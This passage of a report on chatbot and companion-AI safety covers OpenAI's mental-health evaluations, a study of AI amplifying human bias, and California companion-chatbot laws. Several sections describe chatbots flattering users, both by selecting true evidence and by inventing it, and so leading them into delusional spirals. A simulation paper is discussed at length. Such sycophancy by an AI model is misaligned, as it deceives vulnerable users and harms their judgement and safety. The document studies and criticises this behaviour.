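| Good replies in OpenAI's automated tests, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

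In the first row, the suicide and self-harm figure includes only users with explicit signs of planning or intent. Santa Clara University puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people and 0.15% would be 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one group, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

The clinicians' results don't confirm OpenAI's estimate of a 65% to 80% reduction. OpenAI compared the October model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI also doesn't give the rate of undesired replies in live use. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of sensitive conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

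The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases where its existing models didn't yet give ideal replies. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly, and a new model that made different mistakes could score better without being safer overall. Language models graded the replies. The addendum also reports that the October model answered 52% of the factual questions in one test incorrectly, up from 49%. This small increase shows why a company should rerun its other tests after a safety fix.

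Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI calls this fair. If they judged half the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Experts can therefore guide fixes, but a company shouldn't treat one clinician's verdict as the correct answer and should have several people judge the most serious cases.

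OpenAI's standard tests for future models now include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. This should make it harder for the same faults to return unnoticed. But all its published results describe the model's replies, not whether users recovered sooner, sought help or came to less harm.

OpenAI's later work deals with danger that builds up over several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of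 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note about suicide risk could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later chats. The work doesn't yet cover delusions like Brooks's.

According to Santa Clara University, Adler has cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that make them look good. Outside tests offer some check on this. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a delusional user, and 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude responded more safely than Grok and Gemini. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps and websites people use. They usually send prompts directly to the model, so their results may miss the effects of features such as memory.

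People have also taken their complaints to court. Moore et al. (2026) report that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations including dependency, delusions and suicide. A lawsuit can force a company to respond, but it usually comes long after a support team could have acted.

### Rewards and shared reports for AI flaws

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a similar programme for safety and abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The programme excludes tricks that only make a model use rude language or otherwise break content rules. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if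 they give a direct path to user harm and have a specific fix, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

These conditions suit a flaw that lets an attacker steal a student's chat history, but they suit Brooks's experience much less well, because nobody could easily reproduce a three-week conversation or fix its effects with one change. A companion company that relied on rewards would probably hear more about clever attacks than about users who were slowly becoming dependent, so it also needs an ordinary reporting channel for those users.

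A flaw can also affect several companies' products, especially when they run on the same model, and the person who finds it usually has to tell each company separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked for the name of the model but not its version or how the person had used it. Developers said they needed those details to find the fault, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's app.

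Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form, FLARE-AI, with six required fields and follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers. The reporter fills it in once and can send a standard report to several developers, security organisations and public incident databases. The form also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which only one of the 12 existing reporting systems did. This could matter for companion apps, because someone who attaches such material to a report may be distributing it illegally.

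A shared form can get a report to the right companies, but it can't make them act on it. The people consulted were mainly experts, and a form that works for a security researcher may be too demanding for a frightened teenager. Sharing intimate conversations also puts users' privacy at risk. If the companion company tells its model's developer about the woman with epilepsy, it should send only the exchange about her tablets and leave out her name.

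## Making users more aware of what the system does

Many people never report a harmful conversation because they haven't noticed anything wrong with it. Others misunderstand what the system can do. Allan Brooks, for example, knew he was talking to an AI but didn't know that it couldn't send their conversation to a human reviewer.

User awareness can therefore mean several things, so a company has to decide which it wants before it can tell whether it has succeeded. The table divides awareness into four parts that a company can test.

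| What the user should understand | How to test it | Method to try |
|---|---|---|
| The system's limits | Ask what it can and can't do | Notices |
| Whether an answer is bad | Plant errors in some answers and see which answers she rejects | Explanations and shown uncertainty |
| The system's influence on her | Compare how much her own judgements changed with how much she thinks they did | Practice with corrected errors |
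| What her feedback does | Ask what happens after she presses thumbs-up | A visible record of how the company used it |

A notice can state a limit in one line, such as "I can't send this conversation to our staff, but this form can."

An AI tutor can help a student judge an answer by showing its working and saying how sure it is. The stated certainty helps only if it is accurate, meaning that answers marked 90% certain are right nine times in ten. A clear explanation can also make a wrong rule more convincing, so it may be safer to teach the student a check that doesn't depend on the tutor. For example, a student who gets x = 5.5 for 2(x + 3) = 14 can substitute it back, find that the left side equals 17, and see that the answer is wrong. A test of this skill has to include correct answers too, because a student who rejects everything will catch every error but get no help from the tutor.

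When practicing with corrected errors, a student writes down her own answer, sees the tutor's, and then sees the correct one. After twenty problems, the software can show her how often she gave up a right answer for the tutor's wrong one. People may need this kind of evidence because they seem to be poor judges of how much an AI has changed them.

### How an AI amplified a small bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) measured this influence in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

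The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as "more sad". The same network showed almost no bias when trained on the correct answers.

The network amplified the bias because the human judgements were also noisy, with an accuracy of 63%. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". Because these labels were unrelated to the faces, the network could maximise its accuracy by always giving the more common answer, and it did so for every set. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with the same three-point bias, its bias stayed at three points.

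Another 50 people first judged sets of faces on their own and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more sets with the network, each time giving their own answer, seeing the network's, and deciding whether to change theirs. Over time, the answers they gave before seeing the network's became more biased, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying its answers.

Three more groups of 50 helped to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that an AI had produced them.

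| Source of the answers | What the researchers told participants | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Own "more sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant change |

People's answers were nearly three times as effective at changing participants' minds when participants believed the answers came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants thought the AI was better at the task. If so, it was reasonable for them to learn from it, even though doing so made them more biased.

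The researchers demonstrated each half of the two-way loop, but they didn't run a second cycle by retraining the network on the newly biased judgements.

### Whether people noticed the influence

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the moving dots on a screen were going right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of the same size in both directions. Again, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

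After 30 rounds with the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in follow-up studies in which 50 people used only one algorithm for longer. Their bias reached about 5 points with the biased algorithm, and their error fell by about 3.6 points with the accurate one.

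Glickman and Sharot then asked participants how much each algorithm had influenced them. Participants rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, although the researchers measured the same amount of change from both. They also rated the biased algorithm as no more influential than the noisy one, which hadn't biased them.

The ratings support the claim that participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence compared with the accurate one's. This is narrower than the paper's claim that they were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect. Some participants may also have taken "influence" to mean how much they had chosen to rely on each algorithm. But a company that surveyed its users about influence would have the same problem, and its users would probably underreport the influence it most needed to find.

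In a third experiment, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these images for 1.5 seconds each, participants picked a white man as the probable financial manager from a line-up of six people in 38% of choices, up from 32%. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

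None of these tasks involved a conversation, a lesson or a relationship, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effects last. They suggest that making people aware of AI-induced bias might reduce it, but this still needs testing. Their results more directly support using accurate algorithms, since the accurate one improved people's judgement without any warning.

### How a forewarned, rational user can still be misled

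A company might hope that users who know about sycophancy will allow for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines this hope using a mathematical model, without human participants. In a delusional spiral, a user becomes more and more confident of something false while talking to a chatbot.

The simulated user wants to settle one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but she begins 50% confident in each answer. She then goes through 100 rounds of conversation:

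- She voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her confidence in each answer.
- The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one of them.
- She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability.

An impartial chatbot picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply presents whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all and simulated 10,000 conversations at each level. They call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer.

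At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each message that points to danger multiplies the odds she gives to danger by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each message that points to safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more messages for danger than for safety, which brings the odds to about 130 to 1. If the chatbot always flatters, one expression of doubt can start this process. The chatbot confirms the doubt, her confidence in danger rises from 50% to 60%, and she is more likely to voice the doubt again in the next round.

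Half the simulated users became sure of the false answer when every reply was sycophantic, compared with almost none when the chatbot was impartial. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies still misled significantly more users than the impartial one. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage than the sycophantic one at every level.

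Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the user says she thinks vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot mentions evidence of danger 40% of the time. A sycophantic one that can't lie does so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). So most of what she hears is true evidence of danger, even though most of the evidence points to safety. A companion that cites a real source for every statement could mislead its user in the same way.

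The researchers then modeled a user who had been warned. She knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she tried to work out how often this one was flattering her while she considered the original question. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 60%, they became less common again because the flattery was easy to detect. In this model, a company that cut flattery from 80% of replies to 40% could put warned users at greater risk while making the chatbot safer for users who had not been warned.

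Combining the warning with a truthful chatbot didn't solve the problem either. A user who had been warned was in more danger from a truthful but sycophantic chatbot than from one that made things up, probably because selected facts look much more like honest evidence.

Several assumptions make the model's user more vulnerable than a real person. She has no other source of information, so she can't ask a doctor, a friend or, as Brooks did, a second chatbot. She also starts 50% confident in a false claim that many people would find absurd. Chandra and colleagues report that a more sceptical starting point lowers the rates but leaves the pattern the same.

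In other ways the model is too optimistic. It assumes a notice that explains the chatbot's strategy more completely than any real notice does, and a user who calculates better than any real person. Dohnány and colleagues describe how a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases can reinforce each other, and they include growing social isolation among the results. As a user withdraws from other people, her situation becomes more like the one in the model.

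Real users also don't always become sceptical when they notice flattery. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks, and an accountant called Eugene Torres who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, both suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on. The paper cites user studies in which some people discounted a chatbot they saw as a yes-man, while others accepted its agreement as valid or even welcomed it. Other users never notice the flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants called an agreeable model "objective". A company that tests a warning should check what users believe a week later, because many could repeat the warning correctly and still be misled.

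### Notices and reminders

The most common notices tell users that a chatbot isn't human or that it can make mistakes. These notices may correct a false belief about what the system is, but the evidence that they protect people's judgement is weak. In the face experiment, the label "AI" made participants more likely to follow the answers. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, telling participants that an AI had written the advice didn't reduce its effect on them.

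Labeling a chatbot as an AI can change how people feel about talking to it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which people shared more about themselves, and felt better supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. An honest label may therefore protect some users' privacy but give them less of the comfort they came for. Companies should expect this loss, but it doesn't justify deceiving users.

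UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that constant reminders that a chatbot isn't human could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. A man who talks to his AI companion because he has nobody else probably knows that it is software, and a reminder every evening may mainly make him think about being alone.

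Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are making an argument, not reporting a trial, and they accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. They want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works. A company could help by randomly assigning users to different reminders, or to none, and measuring their loneliness and dependence a month later.

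General warnings about mistakes have a similar weakness. According to a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may not be enough to protect users who instinctively treat a chatbot as a person, and even better designs may fail to override that instinct. The student with the bracket problem also can't tell from the warning which answer to doubt. A message next to a doubtful step, asking her to put her answer back into the equation, would at least give her a way to check.

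Break reminders need their own test because users can ignore them. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness, but that doesn't show what happens when a user dismisses a reminder. A company could easily measure how many people stop within five minutes of a reminder, and whether they use the system for longer the next day.

### Teaching people how software reads their feedback

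The fourth part of awareness, knowing what one's feedback does, could help the system as well as the user. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to judge the way the training software assumes they do.

Participants compared short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid, gaining and losing points on its way to a goal. The software can assume that people prefer either the clip with more points or the one with better decisions. In the paper's lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. If the software mistakes one kind of judgement for the other, it will draw the wrong conclusions from people's choices.

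The researchers compared several ways of getting people to choose in a way closer to one of these rules. They also tested whether software trained on these people's choices learned to drive better than software trained on the choices of an untaught group.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the software learn better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both rules | Yes, for both |
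| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes, for both rules | Yes for decisions, no for points |
| Taught it on one task and tested another | 10 | Yes for points, no for decisions | Yes, for both |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly for points, not significantly for decisions | Yes, for both |
| Changed the wording on a task involving chance | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

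The first method is only a demonstration, because a real company doesn't know the numbers behind people's preferences. The results for the practical methods are mixed. The paper concludes that all the training improved what the software learned, but in one of its own results the software did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate the quality of decisions tired people before they reached the second task. One reworded question also moved people towards a rule it wasn't meant to teach.

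The groups were very small, and the statistical tests seem to treat each person's roughly 50 choices as independent evidence, which makes the effects look more certain than they are. The two rules also differ mainly when people judge a series of decisions. Most training of language models uses ratings of single replies, where the difference largely disappears, so these results can't be applied directly to thumbs-up ratings.

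Rewording the question is the cheapest method, and it is still worth trying with a tutor. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with questions such as "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A tutoring company could ask some students whether they liked a reply and others whether it would help them solve the next problem alone, then check which group's answers better predict success on that problem.

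Telling people that their feedback will train a system can change what they say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which annotators adjusted their judgements when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own views to teach it norms they thought it should follow. A student who knows that her thumbs-down will affect next term's pupils may rate an annoying hint more fairly. The same knowledge would also help someone who wants to skew the system's answers, for instance to promote an energy drink.

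A visible record would show users what happened to their feedback. If the company changed the tutor's instructions, the record could be specific, such as "You and 60 other students told us the tutor gave away answers. Since 3 March it has offered a hint first." If the company retrained the model, it often can't trace the effect of a single vote, but it can say that it used the vote along with 40,000 others and report how the model's test results changed. It should also tell users when it discarded their feedback, although it may have to keep the details of its filters from people trying to evade them.

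Neither Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nor Glickman and Sharot tested whether *giving* feedback makes people more aware of a system's limits or its influence. There appears to be no trial of this, and until there is one, a company shouldn't claim that its thumbs-up button educates users. The nearest evidence is that Eedi tutors said they had learned from correcting an AI's drafts, but they were experienced teachers describing their own impressions. A company could test this by randomly giving half its students feedback buttons and a record of the results, while the other half used the same tutor without them. A month later, it could plant errors in the tutor's answers and compare how many each group caught.

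### What California requires of companion providers

The California Legislature's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), relies mainly on notices and crisis procedures. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes simple voice assistants, some video game characters, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd note in *SB 243*.

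| Duty under SB 243 | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Notice to all users | A clear statement that the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled |
| Users known to be minors | A statement that they are talking to an AI, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and reasonable measures against sexual content |
| Suitability | A warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
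| Crisis protocol | A published procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, with referrals to crisis services for users who express such thoughts |
| Reporting from July 2027 | A yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of the procedures, sent to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention |

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, so Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to display the notice even if most users would realise they are talking to an AI.

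An earlier draft of the law, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, went further and required reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The enacted law leaves this out. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments also dropped the three-hourly reminders for adults and replaced outside audits with companies' own reports, and some supporters withdrew.

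SB 243's notices address only one of the four parts of awareness, knowing what the system is, which has the weakest evidence of protecting users. The law doesn't help users spot a bad answer, notice the chatbot's influence or find out what their feedback does. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about isolated users, dropping the repeated reminders for adults may have done little harm. The draft's limits on encouraging more use would have regulated the product itself.

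The three-hour interval also misses a common kind of heavy use. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening spends 730 hours a year with it, but may never trigger the reminder the law requires.

The crisis protocol has a clearer purpose, since a person in danger may need a phone number whether or not she understands how the system works. But the yearly count of referrals won't show whether the referrals help. A rise could mean more users in distress, better detection or more false alarms. Because SB 243 limits the reports to the items it lists, they also won't show whether the reminders lead anyone to take a break.

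California will replace its rules for minors under SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July.

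According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, Adam's Law keeps periodic notices for children but adds many rules about the product. By default, a companion must limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, send no push notifications, and keep no lasting memory of conversations, though some exceptions to the memory rule apply from age 16. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children disproportionately, claiming to have feelings, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. The law also limits the use of children's personal information beyond what the service or its safety requires, which could restrict training on children's chats.

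These duties fit the research better than SB 243's reminders do. Chandra and colleagues recommend reducing sycophancy itself because warnings leave some users at risk. Jain and colleagues' findings suggest that the limit on memory may help reduce it. The daily limit would apply to a teenager who talks for two hours every evening, but the three-hour reminder would not. However, nobody has yet measured what these limits do for children, and a child who reaches the limit on one app can open another.

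Adam's Law also requires something close to a test of awareness. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must check with a representative sample of children and parents that they can find, understand and use the safety features. A child could pass by finding the parental controls without realizing that the companion had changed her opinion of a friend. Companies could test for this at little extra cost by asking the same children for their opinions before and after a conversation, then asking how much they thought the companion had influenced them. The law does not cover some educational chatbots, so such tests may be voluntary for developers of AI tutors.
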